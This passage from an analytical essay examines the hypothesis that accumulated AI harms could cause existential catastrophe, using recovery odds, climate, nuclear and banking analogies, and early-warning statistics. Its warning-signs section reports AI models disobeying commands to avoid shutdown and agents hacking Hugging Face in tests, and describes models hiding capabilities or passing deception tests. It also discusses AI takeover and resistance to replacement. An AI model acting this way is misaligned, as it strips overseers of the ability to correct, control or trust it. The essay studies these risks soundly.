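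Knowledge can also exist somewhere in the world without being usable by the people who need it. Rodriguez describes the Franklin expedition, in which more than 100 explorers slowly died in the Arctic because they couldn't hunt as the local Inuit did. Practice at recovering may also matter, and modern civilization has had very little of it. Jehn cites a study of population declines over the last 30,000 years, in which Riris and colleagues found that societies with more frequent declines tended to recover faster.

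Survivors might also rebuild and then collapse again, possibly for good. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026) describes a simulation of a civilization that uses up its resources, collapses and recovers with fewer resources. When little of the resource base came back after each collapse, the civilization collapsed and recovered three times in 1,000 years. With faster depletion there were up to eight cycles, and under some settings the last collapse was permanent. Slow depletion and strong recovery prevented collapse. The simulation doesn't establish which settings resemble the real world.

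Suppose that people have a 90% chance of rebuilding after any collapse, and that a rebuilt civilization has a 50% chance of avoiding another one. If S is the chance that they eventually rebuild for good, then

S = 0.9 × (0.5 + 0.5S),

which gives about 82%. If a rebuilt civilization has only a 10% chance of avoiding another collapse, S falls to 47%. A civilization destroyed by its own technology might well face such odds, because its successors could rediscover the same technology.

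### Three existential endpoints

Most of these arguments apply to a collapse from any cause, so showing that AI could cause a collapse doesn't show that the collapse would be permanent. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Mikołaj Sienicki and Krzysztof Sienicki argue that large-scale harm needs a further causal argument before it counts as existential. They distinguish three endpoints:

- Human extinction, when no living members of *Homo sapiens* remain.
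- Irreversible civilizational collapse, when people may survive but permanently lose the capacity to preserve or rebuild a viable civilization.
- Permanent human disempowerment, when people lose their influence over civilization's direction for good.

In a typical route to one of these endpoints, an AI failure or misuse has serious effects, the effects spread, and attempts to stop them fail. This leads to a civilization-scale catastrophe from which people fail to recover. Sienicki and Sienicki want separate support for each step. Kasirzadeh's 2040 scenario goes as far as the catastrophe, but she doesn't explain what would stop the survivors from rebuilding.

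A claim that a collapse is permanent needs a reason why recovery would remain out of reach. Sienicki and Sienicki conclude that nobody can infer permanence from a failure to recover by a particular date. If survivors still had no industry 500 years after a collapse, for example, that would be equally consistent with Jehn's estimate of a 5,000-year recovery and with permanent stagnation.

They also point out that making catastrophes rarer can make the remaining ones more likely to be irrecoverable. Suppose there is a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe, including a 1% chance of an irrecoverable one. A new policy mostly prevents milder disasters, cutting the total risk to 5% and the irrecoverable part to 0.8%. The chance that a catastrophe would be irrecoverable, if one happened, has risen from 10% to 16%, even though the policy has reduced both risks.

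### How AI could make the damage permanent

Humanity could die out while it is weakened. The blackouts in Kasirzadeh's scenario would leave farmland, buildings and the climate mostly intact, much like the mildest case in Rodriguez's analysis. Even if billions of people died, extinction would probably require a second disaster, which Rodriguez deliberately leaves out. AI could help someone cause one, for example by engineering a pathogen that spreads after hospitals and vaccine factories have stopped working. But the disease would spread more slowly among scattered survivors, and laboratories would also have lost electricity. AI probably makes extinction after a collapse only somewhat more likely.

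AI could have a larger effect on whether survivors can rebuild. Rodriguez expects recovery to become much harder once the people who ran the old systems have died. If AI has been doing the engineering and much of the medicine for two generations, few such people may exist even on the first day after a collapse. Survivors would also lose any knowledge they could reach only through a data center when the power failed. But books would survive, and survivors could learn a great deal from a small AI model on a solar-powered laptop. These losses, like hysteresis, are more likely to delay recovery than prevent it.

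AI could also help a tyranny last. Past dictators relied on soldiers, police and informers who could turn against them, and they faced foreign rivals. AI could watch everyone and do much of the work those people did, and a regime that ruled the whole world would have no foreign rivals. Accumulated AI harms might make such a regime more likely, since people exhausted by years of disorder may accept a ruler who promises to end it.

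Kemp's work suggests that such a regime might not last. According to Grist, he thinks hierarchies contain the causes of their own downfall, as the people at the top take more and more wealth and power. This may have been true partly because rulers needed the people they exploited, and AI could reduce that need. The three endpoints don't fit tyranny well, because a dictator and a small inner circle would still have plenty of influence. Tyranny counts as permanent human disempowerment only if the definition includes cases where people in general lose influence but a few keep it.

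Survivors of a collapse might also regain all their technology and use it to maintain a brutal regime. For Belfield, the more important question is which ethical and political systems would dominate the rebuilt world.

Finally, people could lose control to AI systems, either in a takeover or through gradual disempowerment. No other technology could cause this. The loss would be permanent if AI systems resisted being replaced, or if people lost the skills and institutions they needed to regain control.

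AI therefore seems to increase the risk of a bad outcome becoming permanent most when technological civilization keeps working, since lasting tyranny and lasting AI control both depend on it. This is a problem for Kasirzadeh's hypothesis, because the collapse it requires would disable many of the systems best able to make a bad outcome permanent.

### Very low wellbeing

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne define an existential threat by extinction, partial extinction or a serious loss of autonomy. In response, Vredenburgh argues that extremely low wellbeing should count too. In a world with huge numbers of AI agents, or with superintelligent ones, people might have to compete with AI for resources and lose. Their lives could become so bad on average that she would put the outcome on a par with extinction.

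This changes less under Bostrom's or Ord's definition, because a future in which people always live badly would already be a drastic loss of humanity's potential. But both definitions require the loss to last, so decades of misery followed by recovery would be terrible but not existential. Vredenburgh doesn't discuss duration, but her comparison with extinction is much more convincing if the misery is permanent.

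Her proposal adds more to Sienicki and Sienicki's three endpoints, because people could survive, keep a functioning civilization and still vote, but have too few resources to live well. In most cases their misery would probably show that they had already lost control, since people with real influence would vote for a larger share. But voters might have influence over many decisions and still be unable to win an economic competition with AI.

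The judgment also depends on whose wellbeing matters. Vredenburgh considers only people. Greaves takes an impartial point of view and allows that another kind of being could replace humans without catastrophe if the new beings were intelligent and sentient. Someone who counted the wellbeing of the AI agents in Vredenburgh's world might judge that world much less harshly if the agents had good lives, but not if they felt nothing.

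### Damage that is probably permanent

Nobody living through a collapse could be sure that it was permanent. *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) illustrates this problem with a worldwide totalitarian regime from which humanity has only a slight chance of escaping. Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe requires permanent destruction of potential, so the regime wouldn't qualify if humanity did escape. But it would be strange to deny that the regime is an existential catastrophe, since people should try to prevent it for the same reasons they should try to prevent a permanent one.

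Their solution, which Greaves later developed, is to define an existential catastrophe as any event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. Expected value is the average value of the possible futures, weighted by their probabilities.

Suppose that a good long-term future is worth 100 units, any other future is worth nothing, and humanity has an 80% chance of the good one. The expected value is 80. Accumulated AI harms then lead to a collapse from which humanity has a 20% chance of recovering. If a recovered civilization would again have an 80% chance of a good future, the expected value after the collapse is

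0.2 × 0.8 × 100 = 16.

The collapse has destroyed 80% of the expected value. Greaves suggests that a "large fraction" could reasonably mean 90% or 50%, so the collapse counts as an existential catastrophe with a 50% cutoff but not with a 90% one. If the recovered civilization were likely to have worse politics, and so only a 30% chance of a good future, the expected value would be 6, a loss of 92.5%, which exceeds both cutoffs.

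With a 97% chance of recovery, the low end of Rodriguez's range, the expected value falls only from 80 to 77.6, a loss of 3%, if the recovered civilization has the same prospects as the old one. The loss would exceed half only if the chance of recovery were below 50%. To argue for a loss that large, someone who accepts Rodriguez's odds for collapses in general has to explain how AI would roughly halve them, or why the recovered world would be much worse.

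If humanity does recover, its expected value rises from 16 back to 80. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call such a large gain an existential eucatastrophe. Under the 50% cutoff, the collapse would still have been an existential catastrophe, even though it wasn't permanent. Greaves also considers a definition based on the value actually lost. Under that definition the collapse would not count as an existential catastrophe, but people might have to wait thousands of years to find that out.

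The same loss could build up through many small steps, none of them close to either cutoff. Greaves discusses a version of the definition that handles this case by comparing expected value at two times rather than judging a single event. If expected value fell steadily from 80 in 2030 to 16 in 2060, an existential catastrophe happened between those years, at least with the 50% cutoff. This version fits the accumulative pathway well, though someone who compared only consecutive years would never find a catastrophe.

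It also covers losses that people don't notice. In an example from Greaves, a dictatorship has used AI to make itself permanent. Only its inner circle knows this, and everyone else still hopes to overthrow it. If expected value depends on objective chances rather than on what people believe, most of the loss happened when the regime took power.

All these definitions require a judgment about which futures are good. In *Democratising Risk*, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp object that defining existential risk by lost value ties the field to one group's values. A person who thought that small farming communities could live well forever might not regard a failure to industrialize again as an existential catastrophe, and would set the value of that future well above zero. In the example, if people who never recovered still had a future worth 60 units, the expected value after the collapse would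 be

0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 60 = 64,

a loss of only 20%. Two people could therefore agree completely about the chance of recovery and still disagree about whether the collapse was existential.

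## Climate change, nuclear arsenals and financial crises as models

Nobody has seen AI harms bring down a society, so Kasirzadeh supports the accumulative hypothesis partly by comparing these harms with older dangers. Her main comparison is with greenhouse gases. One car journey barely changes the climate, but all emissions together may change it greatly and irreversibly. She argues that AI harms could add up in the same way. She also mentions nuclear weapons, which states built up a few at a time.

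In a footnote, Kasirzadeh quotes Ord's contrast between nuclear weapons and climate change. Nuclear weapons came from an unpredictable scientific breakthrough, a few powerful actors control them, and they pose a small risk of sudden catastrophe. Climate change comes from the gradual scaling up of old technologies and the combined small effects of everyone's choices, and its onset is delayed. Ord thinks some level of climate catastrophe is certain, so the main uncertainty is how bad it will be.

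The passage fits her argument awkwardly, because Ord treats the two dangers as opposites while she uses both as examples of accumulation. AI seems to fall between them, since huge numbers of people use it but a few companies build the most capable models.

The decisive pathway can also involve many small contributions. Vredenburgh points out that each decision to build a slightly more advanced AI may add very little to the risk of a decisive catastrophe, even if all such decisions together add a lot. The comparison between the accumulative pathway and greenhouse gases therefore has to depend on more than the size of each contribution.

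### Carbon dioxide and AI harms

| Feature | Greenhouse gases | AI harms |
|---|---|---|
| Measurable stock | The concentration of carbon dioxide in the air | None |
| Known physics | More carbon dioxide traps more heat, by an amount scientists can estimate | No known law connects AI harms to the fragility of a society |
| Identified thresholds | Estimates for reefs, ice sheets and forests, but not for societies | None |
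| Common unit | A tonne of carbon dioxide | None |
| Lag | Decades or longer | Short for lost jobs, possibly decades for lost skills |
| Reversibility | Slow, and impossible for some systems within centuries | Varies, and mostly unknown |
| Who benefits | People who use or sell fossil fuels, while the harm reaches everyone | People who use or sell AI, while much of the harm reaches others |

The comparison works fairly well for lag and for who benefits, but badly for anything that requires measurement.

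Climate scientists can estimate what a given amount of carbon dioxide will do. Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Climate Endgame*, cite the best estimate of the UN's climate science panel, the IPCC, which is that each doubling of the concentration eventually warms the planet by about 3 °C. If the concentration rises from C₀ to C, and S is the warming per doubling, then

eventual warming = S × log₂(C/C₀).

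A 50% increase would therefore cause about 3 × 0.585, or 1.8 °C, of warming. The uncertainty is large, because S is likely between 2.5 °C and 4 °C and has an 18% chance of being above 4.5 °C. But scientists can express that uncertainty in numbers because they know which quantity to measure.

Carbon dioxide emissions can be added together because the gas mixes through the atmosphere, so a tonne has the same effect on the climate wherever it is emitted. AI harms have no comparable total, because nobody knows how to add a deepfake to a lost job. Suppose one country has 1,000 serious data leaks and loses 50,000 jobs to AI, while another has 200 leaks and loses 100,000 jobs. If a leak counts as much as 10 lost jobs, the totals are 60,000 and 102,000, so the second country is worse off. Counting a leak as 100 lost jobs changes the totals to 150,000 and 120,000, which makes the first country worse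 off. A total would also leave out the interactions between harms, which are central to the accumulative hypothesis.

Researchers could measure the computing power that AI uses, but this would be more like measuring the world's energy use than its carbon dioxide emissions, because the same computers can screen for cancer or run a disinformation campaign. An extra tonne of carbon dioxide adds to warming wherever it comes from, whereas an extra AI system may leave a society weaker or stronger.

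Climate science is also ahead on thresholds, though by less than it first appears. *Earth System Tipping Points and Risks* (Abrams, Armstrong McKay et al., 2025), part of the 2025 Global Tipping Points Report, expresses high confidence that the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets have thresholds beyond which they would collapse irreversibly, and judges that both have been at risk since about 1 °C of warming. Warming and deforestation together put the Amazon rainforest at risk below 2 °C. *Warm Water Coral Reef Chapter Q&A* (McField, Pearce-Kelly and Roman-Cuesta, 2025) puts the threshold for warm-water coral reefs between 1 °C and 1.5 °C, with a central estimate of 1.2 °C, which warming had already passed by reaching about 1.35 °C.

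These thresholds are for ice, trees and coral. *The existential risk space of climate change* (2022) says the size and timing of the threats to human systems remain "elusive". The accumulative hypothesis requires a threshold for society as a whole, which climate scientists haven't found either.

Abrams and colleagues describe a kind of threshold called rate-induced tipping, which may be especially relevant to AI. A system fails in this way when conditions change faster than it can adapt, even though it could have survived the same change at a slower pace. For example, the Atlantic currents that help keep northern Europe warm appear sensitive to the speed of warming as well as the amount.

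Job losses could work similarly. Suppose AI eliminates 40% of a country's jobs and about 2.5% of workers retire each year. Over forty years, the country would lose 1% of its jobs annually, and employers could make these cuts through retirements alone, though young people would need other work. Over ten years, it would lose 4% annually, and employers would have to dismiss many people. Even a perfect measure of the total harm would not show this difference.

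The delay between cause and effect is a better point of comparison. Oceans absorb heat and lock in warming for decades, as Future Earth's *10 New Insights in Climate Science 2026/2027* (2026) explains. The loss of skills to AI can likewise stay hidden until the last people with those skills retire.

A delay hides damage, but it can also give people time to prevent the worst of it. A 2026 review by Paul Ritchie and colleagues found that the world could reach up to eight tipping points below 2 °C of warming. But *Global warming must peak below 2°C to limit tipping point risks* (Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, 2026) reports that some systems respond slowly, so they might survive if temperatures passed the threshold only briefly. Coral reefs respond too quickly to benefit much. Similarly, people could recover lost skills as long as someone was left to teach them.

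Some AI harms may be easier to reverse than climate change. Kemp and colleagues cite a model in which the West Antarctic ice sheet begins to shrink irreversibly at about 2 °C of warming and does not regain its present form even if temperatures return to today's level. A company can switch off a harmful recommender system in a day, although the trust it damaged may take much longer to recover.

Climate change and AI also involve similar incentives. The people who benefit from emissions or from AI don't bear all the harm, so they have reasons to continue. Future Earth reports that climate researchers can now trace a specific harm to a particular emitter, and it also describes organized efforts to deny, delay and weaken climate policy. Kemp and colleagues noted in 2022 that emissions were still increasing after thirty years of international efforts. Better measurement of AI harms would help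 people understand the danger, but they might still fail to act on it.

### Whether climate change is an existential risk

Kasirzadeh includes climate change among "other global existential threats", but this is disputed. In 2002 Bostrom classified moderate warming as endurable and counted only runaway warming, in which the release of greenhouse gases strongly reinforces itself, as existential. Something like this may have happened on Venus. Bostrom classed runaway warming as a bang, his term for a relatively sudden extinction, and put it last in a list of bangs ordered roughly by probability. He also hoped that people would have the technology to counteract it.

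Runaway warming wouldn't be a very useful model for the accumulative pathway, because the heat would kill people however resilient their societies were. A closer model would be moderate warming that weakens societies until they collapse. Kemp and colleagues think researchers have neglected such possibilities. They give four reasons for concern:

- Climate change has contributed to the collapse or transformation of many past societies, and to each of the five mass extinctions in the past half-billion years or so.
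- Warming could contribute to other disasters, such as wars and epidemics.
- Food shortages, economic damage and loss of land could combine until many systems fail together.
- A hotter world might be less able to recover from another catastrophe, such as a nuclear war.

The danger to food production, for example, could grow quickly as the planet warms. According to one cited study, the four regions that produce most of the world's maize have a 7% chance each year of production losses above 10% at 2 °C of warming, and an 86% chance at 4 °C.

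"Climate Endgame" argues for studying the worst cases of climate change but doesn't try to show that human extinction is likely. It defines a global catastrophe as the loss of a quarter of the world's population, along with severe disruption of critical systems such as food. It avoids the usual definition of existential risk because that definition depends on people's values, an objection that Kemp, the lead author, had already raised with Cremer.

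Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022), in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, agree that researchers should study such outcomes but think climate science already overemphasizes them. They consider the high-emission scenario that Kemp and colleagues used implausible because it assumes heavy reliance on coal in 2100 and no climate policy. In a high-end scenario they find more plausible, warming reaches 2.1 °C to 3.5 °C by 2100, and economic models estimate the damage at about 2% to 15% of world output. Even in a pessimistic projection, income per person more than doubles in most countries. They also warn that fear of catastrophe can be used to justify terrible policies, citing the coerced abortions under China's one-child policy.

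In *Reply to Burgess et al* (2022), Kemp, Xu and colleagues argue that lower emissions could still lead to high warming if the Earth responds more strongly than expected. They add that moderate warming could also be catastrophic, because the outcome depends on five factors: emissions, the Earth's response, the resulting impacts, the fragility of societies and how people react. If these factors are independent and each has a 99% chance of a non-catastrophic outcome, the chance of catastrophe is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5%.

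The 99% is only an illustration, and the calculation assumes that any one factor could cause a catastrophe by itself. High emissions might not be catastrophic if the Earth responded mildly and societies coped well. If a catastrophe required two particular factors to go wrong together, each with a 1% chance, its probability would be only one in 10,000. But Kemp and colleagues are right that the factors aren't independent. Fragile societies, for example, probably also respond badly.

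More recent tipping-point research doesn't settle the dispute. A June 2026 UN science brief, summarized by United Nations University in *Earth system tipping points*, says that the tipping of any major Earth system would be catastrophic for people and the planet, and may be hard or impossible to reverse on human timescales even if emissions stop. But a change that lasts for centuries could leave humanity's long-term potential mostly intact. Extinction is even harder to cause because, as *Extinction of the human species* (2025) points out, people live in such a wide range of environments.

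Climate change is good evidence that small contributions can add up to a global danger, but not everyone agrees that it is an example of an accumulative existential risk. If someone doubts that moderate warming could permanently ruin humanity's future, the comparison gives them no reason to change their mind about AI.

### Nuclear arsenals

Nuclear weapons are a worse model for accumulating damage. States build their arsenals slowly, but the catastrophe would come from a single war. Vredenburgh uses nuclear war as an example of a decisive risk because a few people control the weapons and could start one intentionally.

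The size of the arsenals matters. Bostrom thinks that an all-out war between the United States and Russia could be an existential catastrophe, but that a smaller nuclear exchange, such as one between India and Pakistan, would not be. Kasirzadeh adds that each new weapon subtly increases international tension. This may be true, but a political crisis or a faulty warning system could also make war more likely, even if no state built another weapon.

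Risk can also add up over time even if damage does not. If the chance of nuclear war were 1% every year, the chance of at least one war in fifty years would be 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%. Cities, courts and hospitals could remain in excellent condition until the war began. A nuclear build-up therefore resembles the long preparation for a sudden takeover in Cotra's scenario more than it resembles the accumulative pathway.

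### Banks before a financial crisis

Vredenburgh gives a financial crisis as the standard example of an "aggregative" risk, her term for an accumulative one. Banks become less resilient over many years without anyone noticing or correcting the problem, and then a shock spreads through the links between them. This can happen without any powerful bank planning it.

In her account, decades of deregulation led banks to hold less cash in reserve. For a long time this seemed harmless, because a bank that ran short could borrow from another. Governments saw few failures that might have persuaded them to impose stricter rules.

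Borrowing between banks can hide a fall in their spare cash. Suppose ten banks each have $5 billion in spare cash, and in an ordinary year one of them suddenly needs $10 billion. It uses its own cash and borrows the rest from the others. If every bank cuts its spare cash by 70%, to $1.5 billion, the ten still have $15 billion between them, so the bank gets what it needs. If each cuts it to $0.9 billion, they have only $9 billion between them, and the bank fails.

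But the banks have become much more vulnerable to an unusual year. If two banks each need $10 billion at once, $15 billion would not cover them, though the original $50 billion easily would have. The loans that protected individual banks from small problems would then spread this larger one, because the banks that had lent to those two would lose some of their money and might fail too.

AI could produce the same pattern. A hospital whose AI diagnostic system fails might borrow doctors from a neighboring hospital. This would not work if several hospitals lost the system at once, or if the neighbor had also stopped training doctors to work without it.

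Financial crises are a better model for AI risk than climate change in several ways. In both finance and AI, the danger comes from losing protections rather than from the build-up of a pollutant. People create the dangerous links between organizations, and each organization may have a sensible reason for making them. A sudden collapse can follow an ordinary shock. People's beliefs can also help cause the collapse, as in a bank run, whereas expectations don't directly change the temperature.

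However, bank losses can be measured in money, which lets central banks run stress tests that estimate whether a bank could survive a sudden loss. AI harms have no such common unit, and Vredenburgh says researchers still need to develop ways to measure how vulnerable social systems are to AI.

Financial systems have also recovered from their crises. The crisis of 2007–2008 spread across countries, and Kemp and colleagues use it as an example of how failures in separate systems can reinforce one another. But farms, factories and workers' skills survived, governments and central banks were strong enough to rescue the banks, and lending resumed. Bostrom's classification counts even a major global recession as endurable. A comparable AI crisis could be much worse if it had already weakened the governments that would have to respond. Even then, it would be existential only if nobody could rebuild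 those governments afterward, and no financial crisis has come close to doing damage that permanent.

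## What warning signs each pathway would give

Someone watching for the decisive pathway would mostly study AI systems, while someone watching for the accumulative pathway would mostly study the societies that use them.

| Pathway | Sign | What an observer could measure | What could mislead the observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive | Dangerous capabilities | Whether an AI can break into well-defended networks or keep itself running without people | The AI may hide an ability |
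| Decisive | Deception in tests | Whether it behaves differently when it seems to think nobody is watching | Better deceivers leave less evidence |
| Decisive | Unauthorized actions | How often agents exceed their instructions | A confused agent can look like a scheming one |
| Accumulative | Slower recovery | How long services take to return after similar shocks | The shocks may have grown |
| Accumulative | Failures that spread further | How many organizations one fault stops | Reporting may have improved |
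| Accumulative | Falling trust | How many people follow official advice in an emergency | The advice may have become worse |
| Accumulative | Dependence that people can't reverse | How much work staff can do with the AI switched off | Organizations rarely try this |

Some warning signs of the decisive pathway have already appeared. In tests, Anthropic's models sometimes disobeyed commands in order to avoid shutdown, and OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. Neither shows that AI could take control and keep it. But researchers can learn a lot from even one such case, because it shows that an AI can do something they had hoped it couldn't or wouldn't do.

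A lack of such signs is harder to interpret, because a test for deception becomes less useful as the models it is meant to catch become more capable. Suppose that one AI model in ten has dangerous goals, and that models with safe goals always pass the test. If dangerous models pass 20% of the time, a pass lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 10% to about 2%. If they are skilled enough to pass 95% of the time, a pass lowers it only to 9.5%.

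Ordinary AI systems don't try to hide the damage they do to society, but a single sign of that damage means little. A hospital that takes a month to recover from a cyberattack may just have been unlucky. Observers have to compare many such events and have some idea of what to look for.

### Slow recovery as a warning

Ecologists face a similar problem, because a lake can look healthy until shortly before it changes abruptly. *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, 2009) describes signs that many kinds of system should show near a threshold. The main one is slower recovery from small disturbances, which also happens in the resilience model. Disturbing a system deliberately to time its recovery is seldom practical, but small disturbances happen anyway, and slower recovery changes the pattern of fluctuations they cause in the system.

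Suppose that a random shock arrives after every interval Δt. Let yₙ be the system's distance from its normal state after shock n, and let λ be the recovery rate. Then

yₙ₊₁ = a·yₙ + σεₙ, where a = e^(−λΔt).

Here εₙ is a random number with mean zero and variance one, and σ sets the typical size of a shock. The number a is the autocorrelation, which measures how closely each state resembles the one before it. The variance, which measures how widely the system fluctuates, is

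σ²/(1 − a²).

As recovery slows, λ approaches zero and a approaches one. Much of the effect of each shock remains when the next one arrives, so the system's fluctuations grow. The table shows the results of these formulas for the recovery rates in the resilience model, with one small shock per unit of time.

| Conditions, r | Recovery rate, λ | Autocorrelation, a | Variance, as a multiple of σ² |
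|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.14 | 1.02 |
| −0.30 | 0.86 | 0.42 | 1.22 |
| −0.38 | 0.19 | 0.83 | 3.16 |

Between the first two rows, the chance that one large shock causes collapse rises from 0.7% to 11%, but the variance rises by only about a fifth. Someone who watched only the variance could easily miss the increased risk. Autocorrelation triples over the same range, so it gives a better early warning here.

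Another possible sign is flickering, when a system briefly enters the other state and then returns. A government repeatedly losing control of a region for a few days might be an example.

These signals are appealing because observers can use them without knowing a system's equations or where its threshold lies. There is some evidence that they work. One study in the 2009 review found rising autocorrelation before all eight of the ancient climate shifts it examined. The study of Pueblo societies by Scheffer and colleagues found the same in the number of trees people felled for building each year. The researchers estimated a probability of about 0.4% that such a consistent rise would occur by chance.

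The Pueblo exception is worrying, though, because the signals gave no clear warning of the transformation that most resembled a collapse. They were erratic before this last transformation, in the late 1200s, which ended with the whole remaining farming population leaving the Four Corners region. The records for this period are short, so the result may be noise, or this transformation may have had different causes from the others.

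### False alarms and missed collapses

Variance can give a false alarm because, under the variance formula, it quadruples when the typical shock doubles in size, even if the system recovers as fast as ever. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* (Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes, 2026) warns that growing noise can look just like a loss of resilience, and recommends measuring recovery rates where possible. AI could cause this confusion by making cyberattacks larger. Larger attacks would be a real danger, but they wouldn't show that society had become more fragile.

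Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, identify classes of systems that always show the early warning signals but never change abruptly. Dakos, Boulton and colleagues (2024), in *Tipping point detection and early warnings in climate, ecological, and human systems*, point out that the signals can also come before a smooth change. This is a serious limitation for the accumulative hypothesis, because slower recovery would fit both the hypothesis and the view of its critics, who often accept that AI may make institutions worse and doubt only that they will suddenly collapse.

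Collapses can also come without warning. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes describe four ways a system can tip into another state: its stability can gradually wear away, random fluctuations can carry it over a threshold, conditions can change too fast for it to adapt, or one large shock can push it over. They expect the classic warning signals only in the first case. Dakos and colleagues think changes that come too fast might also give some warning, but nobody expects these signals before a large shock to a healthy system. If the cyberattack in Kasirzadeh's 2040 scenario could destroy even a strong society, that society's recovery times beforehand would look normal.

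In some models, a system recovers faster as it nears a threshold, so warning signals such as variance and autocorrelation fall instead of rising. According to *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012), some kinds of sudden transition may give no signal.

The signals also require a lot of data. Researchers usually calculate them over a moving window of at least 30 to 50 observations, which is often half the length of the whole record. The record would then need at least 60 to 100 observations, or 60 to 100 years of annual statistics. Collecting that many monthly observations would take only five to eight years, but monthly data help only if the system recovers over months. If public trust takes ten years to recover from a scandal, each monthly measurement mostly repeats the information in the previous one.

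Tests on real data have given mixed results. O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, studied plankton in nine lakes and found that most signals did no better than chance. The best method, which combined data on several kinds of plankton, was right 59% of the time with monthly data and 71% with yearly data, though the uncertainty range for both figures included chance. One version of a machine learning model detected 92% of coming transitions in monthly data, but it also gave false alarms for 80% of the records with no transition coming. If one system in ten were heading for a transition, an alarm from that model would raise the probability that a given system was one of them from 10% to about 11%.

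Dakos and colleagues are more positive. They reviewed about 20 years of real-world studies, including some of human systems, and found that most reported success. *How one might miss early warning signals of critical transitions*, a study of currency markets, describes a similar pattern in papers from 2014 to 2017. O'Brien and colleagues offer a convincing reason for the difference, which is that researchers have mostly tested the signals on systems they already knew had changed abruptly. Such tests can't show how often the signals give false alarms.

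People can also react to a warning. Scheffer and colleagues note in the 2009 review that when traders discover a pattern that predicts prices, they profit from it until it disappears. A public warning that society was becoming fragile might lead people to repair it or to panic. The warning also wouldn't include a date, because a shock can cause collapse well before society reaches the threshold.

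### The objection from complexity

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that nobody could track or predict the combined effects of so many small AI harms, which would make the accumulative hypothesis much less useful for assessing risk. She replies that the hypothesis's complexity is an advantage. She argues that the paperclip story is simple because it leaves out most of how AI interacts with society, and that a model that includes those interactions is more realistic and can help people monitor thresholds, compounding effects and early signs of instability.

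A danger can be real even if nobody can forecast it, and a hypothesis can lead people to measure things they would otherwise ignore. But a more realistic model isn't necessarily more useful for prediction. Knowing that disinformation could worsen a blackout doesn't help much unless someone also knows by how much.

Kasirzadeh's reply is weakest on thresholds. Nobody can tell how close a society is to a threshold without some idea of where the threshold is, and she leaves that to other work. She suggests that researchers set thresholds using risk assessments, past trends, expert opinion and regular monitoring, and she calls the search for early warning signals an open question. The monitoring she describes would answer the objection, but it doesn't exist.

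Early warning signals could partly make up for not knowing the threshold for collapse. If a society took longer every year to recover from similar shocks, that would be a reason for concern even if nobody could say how near collapse was. The decisive pathway also has an unknown threshold, because nobody knows exactly how capable an AI would have to be to take control and keep it. But researchers can at least test the AI, while they can't make a society collapse as an experiment.

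Kasirzadeh also wants researchers to update the thresholds regularly as AI and society change. That makes sense for monitoring, but it makes the hypothesis harder to refute. After ten quiet years, a supporter could still say that the threshold was further away than first thought.

### Measuring how well societies could cope

Some researchers have started measuring resilience without waiting for agreed thresholds. Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, propose to assess countries on three things:

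- Vulnerability means background conditions that make harm more likely, such as heavy reliance on digital services.
- Coping capacity is the ability to respond just after a shock. Stocks of emergency medicine are one possible indicator.
- Adaptive capacity covers longer-term measures such as security standards and training.

Gandhi and colleagues tried the framework on Australia, looking at cyberattacks and chemical and biological attacks. They identified several possible improvements, including larger medical stockpiles and better security practices in government. But they didn't calculate an overall score, and they found it hard to say whether Australia was resilient enough, because they had no standard to judge it by and no comparable scores for other countries.

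The framework has two larger gaps when applied to the accumulative hypothesis. It describes a country at one moment, whereas the hypothesis is about change over time. It also covers preparation for attacks but not slow harms. Gandhi and colleagues considered adding loss of control over AI but thought the definitions were too undeveloped. They left chronic over-reliance on AI and the loss of human skills to future work.

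*Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Simons, Saeri and colleagues, August 2026) adapts the framework to companies that deploy AI agents, to examine how a company's decisions affect everyone else's resilience. Of its 16 indicators, four concern vulnerability, including how much agents may do without human approval. Four concern coping, such as whether someone can quickly stop an agent, and eight concern adaptation, such as whether the company reports incidents publicly.

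Simons and colleagues assessed Microsoft by searching 21 public documents for 306 keywords and sorting the 142 relevant passages by indicator. They deliberately gave no score. Microsoft's documents were strongest on resilience measures that fit its products, such as giving each agent a verifiable identity, testing capabilities and selling security tools. They were weaker on commitments that could cost the company money, such as emergency shutdown and compensation for people its agents harm. Microsoft also encourages customers to move from AI assistants to highly autonomous "digital workers", which Simons and colleagues count as increasing society's exposure.

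These results concern what Microsoft discloses, which may differ from what it does. A company could improve its profile just by publishing more. Simons and colleagues haven't tested whether other researchers would sort the passages the same way, or whether companies that do well on the indicators have fewer incidents.

They suggest using incident databases to check the second point, but those databases are also biased. Many rely on press reports and voluntary submissions, so the number of entries depends on what journalists notice and what companies admit. Simons and colleagues call Microsoft's incident disclosure "thin and inconsistent". The company reported that no "incident-level events" in 2024 resulted from AI malfunction, which is hard to interpret without knowing how it defines such events.

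A rising incident count can also mislead. If people use AI three times as much and report twice as large a share of incidents, the count rises sixfold even though AI is no more dangerous per use. Incident databases are better at recording events with a date and an obvious cause. They can record an AI agent breaking into a company's network, but they probably won't record a generation of doctors gradually forgetting how to diagnose without AI. They are therefore likely to be more useful for the decisive pathway than for the accumulative one.

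Dependence is hard to measure for a similar reason. Figures on use are easy to find, and Microsoft says that 80% of Fortune 500 companies already use agents. But two hospitals may use the same diagnostic system equally often even though only one could manage without it. A better measure would be the share of its normal work an organization could do during a week with its AI switched off. If that share fell every year, people would be losing the ability to stop using AI if they changed their minds about it.

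### What could count for or against the hypothesis by 2036

Ten years of data couldn't show whether a collapse would be permanent, but researchers could use them to test whether AI is making societies more fragile. Because long records are scarce, researchers could compare many places over a few years.

Blackouts would be a good subject, because towns have them fairly often. Suppose that power usually takes 20 hours to return, with a standard deviation of 10 hours, and that researchers want to know whether heavy reliance on AI adds four hours. By a common rule of thumb, they need about

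16 × (10/4)² = 100

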